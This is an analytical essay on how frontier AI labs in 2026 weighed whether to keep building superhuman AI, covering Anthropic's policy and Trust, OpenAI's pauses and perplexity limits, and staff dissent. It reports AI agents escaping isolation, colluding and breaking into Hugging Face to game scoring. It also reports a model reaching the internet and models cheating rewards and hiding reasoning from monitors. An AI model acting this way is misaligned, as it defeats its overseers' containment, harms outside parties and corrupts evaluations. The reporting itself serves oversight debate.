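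There is some evidence that rivals do copy it. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones.

If AI can cure diseases, stopping would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On this view, a lab that leaves the field gives up its chance to reduce the danger and deprives patients of treatment, and gains only the assurance that it isn't responsible for any harm AI does.

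Amodei admits that although a lab has more influence on others if it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate.

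### Why worse news need not change the decision

Suppose there is a 12% chance of catastrophe if a lab stays out and a 10% chance if it builds. (These numbers are invented.) If avoiding catastrophe is what matters, the lab should build. Then new evidence shows that AI is twice as dangerous as everyone thought, and both figures double. Then they double again, and again:

| | Chance of catastrophe if the lab stays out | Chance if the lab builds | Reduction from building |
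|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| After one doubling | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| After two | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| After three | 96% | 80% | 16 points |

The lab should build in every row. In the last row, the lab is helping to make something that will probably cause a catastrophe, and the argument for building is eight times as strong as in the first row.

Nobody in this example has misread the evidence, so impartial outsiders would also tell the lab to build if it asked them only whether building was better than staying out. Asking outsiders to judge the evidence is a way to try to correct the biased weighing that Schultze and colleagues found, which is a different problem.

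Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, so the example's rise from 10% to 20% could have forced it to pause. In 2026 the company wrote that what matters is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Under the newer policy, the same rise would be a reason to pause only if pausing would lower that risk.

The decision changes if the evidence affects one figure more than the other. Suppose the lab learns that its releases push rivals to move faster and test less, and that the chance of catastrophe if it builds is 13%. It should stay out, even though 13% is much lower than 80%. It should also reconsider if its careful methods turn out to work no better than its rivals' careless ones, because the two figures would then be equal.

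A third possibility is that all the labs stop. Suppose that would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 3%, with the remaining risk coming from secret projects and existing models. A single lab can't choose this, but it may be able to make it more likely. If there were a one-in-three chance that the others would stop when it did, the overall risk from stopping would be a third of 3% plus two-thirds of 12%, or 9%, compared with 10% from building. Stopping would be less risky than building as long as the chance of the others stopping too was above about 22%.

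A defender of building would answer that a leading lab can also negotiate a joint stop, perhaps more effectively than one that has stopped building. If a lab that kept building had a 10% chance of securing a joint stop, its overall risk would fall to 9.3%, and stopping would be better only if stopping had at least a 30% chance of bringing the others along. Nobody has good estimates of either chance. The disagreement is partly about whether a lab has more influence over its rivals by stopping or by continuing to build. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that Elon Musk might cooperate if someone seriously pursued a pause, since he has often called superintelligence dangerous.

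### China

The example covers only catastrophes, and Amodei also worries about who would control an AI that worked. If the democracies stopped and China didn't, an authoritarian state might be the first to have superhuman AI. It could use the AI to watch its own people more closely and overpower other countries, and perhaps nobody could ever remove the regime from power. An agreement to stop would be hard to check, and one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Someone who believes this could accept a somewhat higher risk of accidents to keep an authoritarian state from getting superhuman AI first.

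This is a strong argument against all American labs stopping while China is free to continue, but a much weaker one against a single American lab stopping. If Anthropic left the race, China would still have to overtake OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds superhuman AI can control it. If nobody can, an authoritarian government that built it first would lose power along with everyone else, so its leaders would have the same reason to stop as anyone. The stronger the evidence that superhuman AI can't be controlled, the less anyone can expect to gain by building it first.

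Amodei doesn't treat China as a reason to go as fast as possible. By Mowshowitz's account, he argues in Part 2 that the United States has other ways of holding China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. His September plan also includes working with authoritarian governments on safety. *America First* goes further, suggesting that the United States might be able to slow down alone because no other country can yet produce a frontier model. If that is right, China limits how long American labs could pause but doesn't rule out a pause.

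### Evidence about the difference a lab makes

A lab that took the counterfactual argument seriously would want to know whether its presence helps. It could have outsiders test whether its models misbehave less than its rivals' do. Amodei makes this kind of comparison when he writes that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe, though a few incidents can't establish much. The lab could also check which of its safety practices rivals adopted, and whether they dropped those practices after it did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If rivals weakened their own policies after February 2026, that would suggest the influence Amodei describes can also lead labs to weaken their safety practices.

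The lab could also estimate how much it speeds up the field, for instance by checking whether competitors bring forward their releases after its own. This effect is harder to measure, and a lab has little reason to publish an unflattering estimate.

Evidence for stopping together would have to persuade other governments as well as other companies. A reader commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology* asks how Amodei could find evidence that would make China stop, since clear proof of the danger may not exist until someone has built a dangerous model. Agreement also depends on what influential people say is possible. One of Karnofsky's critics argued that people can change political will, and that Amodei could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. When he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", he makes it slightly less feasible.

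Anthropic's policy makes delay depend on whether the company has a clear lead and how safe its competitors are. Findings on either would affect its pace, but the policy includes none that would require it to give up superhuman AI.

Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible fits the counterfactual argument only if catastrophe is certain whoever builds superhuman AI. A careful lab then couldn't reduce the risk, so it would have no reason to take part. But the argument still favours building at 96% and 80%. We can't tell whether the promise would apply there without knowing how likely a catastrophe must be before Anthropic would call safe AI impossible.

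### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The 2026 policy does have a safeguard for the counterfactual argument. Normally the chief executive and a senior safety official approve the company's risk reports. If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI poses a high risk and relies heavily on its own share of that risk being smaller, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company must also explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what benefit, if any, comes from advancing the frontier. Trustees who read such a report could ask whether Anthropic should be building at all.

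Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that five trustees would choose one of the company's five directors at first, and three later. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

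Directors chosen by the Trust were to make up a majority of Anthropic's board by the time the company sold shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that the Trust can generally elect and remove these directors, and that the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. That independence is an advantage over OpenAI's Foundation, which would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI gave up AGI. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

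But the trustees can't halt a training run themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to halt it, or replace them with people who would. The trustees must be consulted about changes to the scaling policy, but only the board approves those changes. Their special shares carry no vote on most other questions, on which a company owned by Amodei and his six co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes.

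Before the prospectus appeared, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees vote with them. The employees wouldn't need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff had to do to defeat their board. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If so, its members may see their job as making sure that Anthropic develops AI responsibly, and may never ask whether it should stop.

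### The share sale and the campaign against it

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

New shareholders can't vote the founders out, so the sale puts less direct pressure on the company than it would on most. Investors can still sell, which would make it harder to raise money and reduce the wealth of every employee who owns shares. The company's spending commitments may matter more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases would equal more than six years of revenue. Anthropic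 could use the computers to run its existing models, but it committed to that much capacity because it expected to grow very fast.

Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A month earlier, Amodei, its chief executive, had written that labs should perhaps not pursue it at all. These positions are compatible if Anthropic hopes for a law that slows every lab equally, but without one, the plan it gave investors conflicts with Amodei's wish to limit recursive self-improvement.

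The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, joined a coalition that attacked the company on this point. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the effort to build such AI reckless.

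Amodei answers the main charge in his essay of 30 November. He writes that the Race to the Top aims to set an example that competitors come under pressure to follow, not to finish a safe AI before rivals finish an unsafe one. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

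The statement is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic published the February revision with a long explanation. Its complaint about racing is harder to answer, given what the company told investors. But the signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they include both Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Nate Soares, who wants the world to stop building superintelligence. Both could sign because the statement condemns how Anthropic presents itself and doesn't ask the company to give up its goal.

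## OpenAI's 2026 pauses and the proposals to limit superintelligence

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 although nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI had already paused some of its work twice that year, both times in response to its own AI agents getting out of environments meant to contain them. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed limits on superintelligence.

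### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when run as AI agents, which work through a task on their own with software tools. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full abilities. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

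OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had worked out a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

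The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. They joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also believed that the scoring would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way but, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check.

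This motive is less frightening than a wish to harm people, but it is likely to recur because labs train their models to score well. The exact numbers are less certain. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents at work, and the records were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

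### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. By 7 August the company had decided that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage dangerous capabilities.

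OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this second stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved its safety research first. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

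To resume, a job had to meet stricter rules on isolation and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one rule, under which the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it started the largest run, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

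The announcement doesn't say who decided on the pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. That suggests the leadership made the decision, though the committee may have pressed for it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting early. It tightened its rules for Astra on preliminary evidence, before *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. DuPont, by contrast, waited for a measured loss of ozone. But OpenAI responded to the confirmed rating by planning stronger safeguards for Astra's release, not by abandoning the model. Its framework requires a developer of a Critical model to "sufficiently minimize" the risks even during development. If nobody knew how to do that, the rule would keep the model on hold indefinitely,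 but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI also cited its competitors as part of its explanation for the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Pachocki describes "an incredible feeling of urgency" and talks about preparing for the same developments outside OpenAI. If others will soon have models like Astra, an accident with Astra is a reason to build defences quickly, and OpenAI expects to use its own advanced models to build them.

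The accident had less effect on OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios reported that both companies were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping". A lab can always blame a competitor's accident on the competitor's carelessness, so an accident may persuade only the lab that had it, even when the cause is common to all labs.

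### The September pause

In early September Pachocki wrote that the time called for "extreme caution" and that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI paused work again two weeks later, after a research model escaped from its training environment and gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

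It is not clear who ordered this pause. It covered only the most capable models, so work on weaker ones could continue. Altman and Brockman later wrote that it hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but did not quantify the harm.

The conditions for resuming are also unclear. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working out a framework for them. It resumed training three days later, so it probably relied on something less rigorous than a safety case.

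By mid-November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give the order takes longer. If the August deadlines still apply, an alert could take half an hour to arrive, and staff could take another half hour to judge it.

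OpenAI had designed its August controls so that one compromised system wouldn't give a model unauthorised access to the internet. About a month later, a model got such access. OpenAI was still installing the controls, so the environment the model escaped from may not have had all of them. But this was the second serious containment failure in under three months, and OpenAI responded to both by improving containment.

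That may have been the right response. Engineers who find a leak in a reactor normally repair the leak. But a company that always repairs and restarts could go through any number of failures without asking whether its reactors can be made safe. Both pauses changed the pace and conditions of OpenAI's work but not its goal, and the company has not published how many failures, or what kind, would make it ask whether superintelligence can be made safe.

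### Did any review ask whether to resume?

METR's review did not address whether the work should resume at all. It covered what the agents had done and why, but not OpenAI's planned remedies, earlier incidents in training, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some other published review may have addressed the question, but OpenAI's own accounts of the pauses discuss only which safeguards it needed in order to continue.

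OpenAI has since invited in more outsiders, announcing a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The four organisations will supply embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. They will assess the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring. If they found that none of these worked, OpenAI would have a strong reason to reconsider whether to build superhuman general AI, but raising that question is not part of the evaluators' assignment.

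An invited reviewer may also find it hard to go beyond its brief. In a footnote, METR says it relies on good working relationships with companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR felt this pressure while reporting on an incident, even though it took no payment for the review apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It would presumably feel more if it were advising the lab that invited it to give up the lab's main purpose.

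### From "why build it" to limits

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI asked why it was building superintelligence and gave two reasons: the technology would lead to a much better world, and trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. The second reason made deciding not to build it seem almost pointless.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman put human control ahead of superintelligence. Even if AI were perfectly aligned with human wishes, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, better alignment alone doesn't justify building a system of unlimited intelligence.

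They propose two principles. The first is that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited, and that these limits should evolve. The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Perplexity, with an example

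Any such limit needs a measure of intelligence that labs can share. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki had argued for eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word of a test text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it assigned to the words that did come next.

Suppose the test has only two words to predict:

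| | Probability given to the first correct word | Probability given to the second correct word | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Newer model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.69 |

The older model gave the pair of correct words a probability of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/16, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. The newer model's perplexity is 2. Loss, the figure researchers usually quote, is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better for both measures, so a limit on intelligence would be a score that labs agree not to go below.

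The case for this measure rests on the claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the many techniques labs use mostly harness intelligence from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. If so, the prediction score tracks the source of a model's abilities. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer idea of its position by publishing its scores. Pachocki says it did so because shared safety measures were urgent.

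A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and perplexity would reflect those improvements. One METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But perplexity measures only pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in this score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025. Since then, pre-training has begun to improve quickly again, so a limit today would restrict more.

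Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

He supports his first objection, about reinforcement learning, with scores from Anthropic's own measure of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

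Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third objection is that the limit might make AI more dangerous. Labs that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The July agents, which were trying to get a score for impossible tasks, show how badly a flawed task can turn out, although they were being tested rather than trained at the time.

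He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder to cheat than one, but labs would have more to argue about, because they would have to agree on all four and on what to do when the measures conflict.

### What the proposal leaves out

As Constantin pointed out, the November statement doesn't say where the first limit is, who checks it, or what happens to a lab that breaks it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab promises not to train a model with a loss below 1.50 until it can monitor its models reliably, and then trains one that scores 1.49. The lab measures the loss itself, on a test text it chose. It can say that the difference is noise, or that its monitoring is now reliable. Even if it admits the breach, the statement sets no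 consequence.

Comparing models from different labs would be even harder. Models predict fragments of words, and companies divide words in different ways. A model that predicts longer fragments has a harder task with each prediction, so its score can look worse than that of an equally good competitor. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between one company's successive models, which avoids most of this problem. That would help outsiders follow a lab's progress, but it wouldn't set a common limit for rival labs.

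Kaplan says labs could adopt the idea individually, each committing not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and withdrew it because its rivals had made no binding promise in return. OpenAI's leaders see this difficulty, since they argue for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under a White House accord in which labs agreed to develop safety standards. Such talks could settle the missing details.

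Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair given what OpenAI had published by the start of December, but it would be too harsh if labs go on to choose a number and appoint someone to check it.

### Is a limit that can rise a change of goal?

According to Faisal, OpenAI says limits on superintelligence could loosen as people become more capable, or as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows.

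Suppose people score 100 on a reliable scale of intelligence, and an agreement bars any AI from scoring above three times the human level, or 300. If better education and tools raise people to 110, the limit rises to 330. AI could keep improving, but its maximum lead over people would stay the same in relative terms. A lab that permanently accepted this rule would have replaced the goal of unlimited superintelligence with a more modest one.

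Suppose the labs become more confident in their safety techniques and raise the limit to five times the human level, then to 50 times. They could keep raising it indefinitely. Each limit would only be a stage on the way to the original goal, with a test to pass before the next. This is a change of conditions, which OpenAI's proposal allows.

If nobody could pass the tests, the limit would in effect be a prohibition. But both reasons OpenAI gives for moving a limit are reasons to raise it. A limit that responded fully to evidence would also fall after bad news. If agents escaped from a model's test environment, for example, labs might have to go back to using a weaker model until they understood why. Neither of OpenAI's pauses led it to do this, and the company went on to train stronger models.

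### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Superhuman general AI combines high intelligence, the ability to do almost any task, and the freedom to act without supervision. A lab could aim for a system that lacks one of these, rather than asking how far to go towards all three.

Microsoft says it has chosen such an aim. In November 2025 it set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman to pursue what he calls humanist superintelligence. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes him describing it as AI that will "work for, in service of, people and humanity". That description excludes almost nothing, since no lab proposes to build AI that works against humanity. He is more specific in preferring systems that are superhuman in particular fields, such as medicine. Under that plan, Microsoft would not build a single system that surpassed people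 at everything and decided for itself what to do.

Suleyman also told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that could run away from its makers. This condition is easier to apply than Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible, because it concerns a particular system. But its scope depends on what "could" means. A strict reading would rule out models as capable as the OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment seven months after he spoke, and perhaps every strong agent now on sale. If the word is read loosely, the promise would apply only once a model had escaped for good, when stopping its development would achieve little.

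### Scientist AI and the case against AGI as a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, would not build a superhuman agent that made plans and carried them out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals in it. The system might know far more than any person. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A researcher might ask which of 20 molecules was most likely to block a virus, and then test the best candidates in a laboratory.

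He also suggests using the Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This makes the proposal useful even if nobody else changes course, but a lab could also adopt a Scientist AI as one more safeguard and go on building agents.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more broadly in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers only appear to agree on what AGI is, and that such a vague goal encourages bad science and hides choices about whose needs AI should serve. They want the field to pursue several specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. Their proposal doesn't prohibit any particular system, so a team could still build a very general model if it needed one to solve a well-defined problem, but it could no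 longer justify a model simply as a step towards AGI.

Adopting that view would change OpenAI's goal, since its mission names AGI. But it might not make the world much safer, because someone could build a dangerous system for a specific purpose, such as automating AI research. By contrast, Bengio's proposal gives little guidance on which problems deserve attention, but it excludes the kind of system he thinks is most likely to escape human control.

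### The same research under a new name

A sceptic could accept all these aims and still doubt that they would change anyone's work. When Microsoft announced its humanist aim, it was investing more in chips and hiring more researchers, like its competitors. A few days earlier, a new contract with OpenAI had freed it to pursue AGI on its own. The new name may describe a new aim, or it may have been a more attractive way to present Microsoft's decision to compete with the other labs.

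Pachocki's account of how AI works strengthens this objection. If most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, the best way to build a superhuman medical system may be to build a superhuman general predictor and specialise it. Microsoft would then have to build most of what it had promised to avoid. A Scientist AI has a similar problem. It has no goals, but somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answer. A short program that automated this process would make the question-answering system part of an agent.

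The objection doesn't show that the aims are empty. AlphaFold can't write a letter or hack a computer, so some specialised systems do need different research. A lab that connects its predictor to tools and trains it to complete long tasks also differs in practice from one that refuses to do either. Outsiders could check for this difference by looking at what a lab trains its models to do.

Bengio is developing his proposal at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. LawZero never planned to build superhuman agents, so it had no such plan to give up. Microsoft is a better test of whether a large company can pursue a different goal, but it kept a large stake in OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so it could profit from superhuman general AI even if Suleyman's team never built any.

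## Lab employees who questioned the goal in 2026

Bengio was able to found an organisation that never planned to build superhuman agents. Researchers at a frontier lab who come to doubt its goal can argue inside the company or leave, and in 2026 people did both. None of them could halt a training run alone, so their influence depended on persuading someone who could.

### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI does most AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier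 of automated AI development".

The signers asked for preparations for a slowdown. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or any lab to give up AGI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this restraint let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause.

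By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The best breakdown by company comes from the first day. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask for the three largest groups, and a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day gives the figure for Meta:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Supported the letter |
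| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Said the world may at some point need to slow AI, and offered to help develop the tools |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No public statement found |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | No public statement found |

The percentages are rough, because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

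Of the 1,134 signatures in akrolsmir's copy, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though the request was mild and Amodei and Pachocki had signed under their own names. Some of the anonymous signers may have just wanted privacy.

The letter is poor evidence that employees' doubts reach a lab's leaders. Several leaders signed it themselves, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. The signers were also addressing Washington, and made no requests of their own boards. John Schulman, chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, came closest to such a request when he wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

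Soares thought the signers had played down the danger. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a modest chance of destroying civilisation or a very large one. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement that the bridge could greatly improve commuting would impress nobody. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording, but thought fewer people would have signed it. Both points seem right. A letter that asked the labs to abandon superintelligence would have revealed much more about staff opinion, even with only 50 names on it.

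### A resignation and a reply

Six weeks later, on 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training there and, before that, at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his resignation post, in which he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument more fully. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone, and he left the industry.

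Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said there was still no plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he wasn't confident that current work would produce one.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree very little about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. The counterfactual argument can explain this. Suppose a researcher believes that their own work lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, that is worth eight million lives on average, and resigning would look almost irresponsible. But if the same work speeds up the race and raises the chance to 10.1%, staying costs eight million lives. Nobody can measure a difference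 that small, so two people with the same fears can reasonably make opposite choices. (So can two people who have merely found good reasons for what they wanted to do anyway.)

Hubinger's reply also shows the limits of Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. A company can have no plan for making superintelligence safe and still believe that one could exist. The promise therefore doesn't apply even if the person in charge of the problem says publicly that the company has no solution and may not be on course to find one.

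Coxon's views were apparently common among his colleagues. According to a New York Times report relayed by Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), one employee remarked in Anthropic's internal chat that Coxon had only made public what staff were already saying. About a dozen people at OpenAI, Meta and Google described similar discussions in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some AI employees had urged senior executives to pause development.

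### Whether to train new models at all

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the companies should stop.

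The people Mills spoke to were especially worried about two problems. First, more capable models are better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If both trends continue, each new model will be harder to check than the last, which is a reason to question training new models as well as releasing them.

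Mills had more than two dozen unnamed sources, a large number for a news story, whom she describes as familiar with the debates. We can't tell from them how common a view is, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter, some of the sources were outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say how many wanted to end training. A week later, VandeHei and Allen reported in the same outlet that some staff want to stop training new models entirely. Their account may rest partly on the same conversations, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

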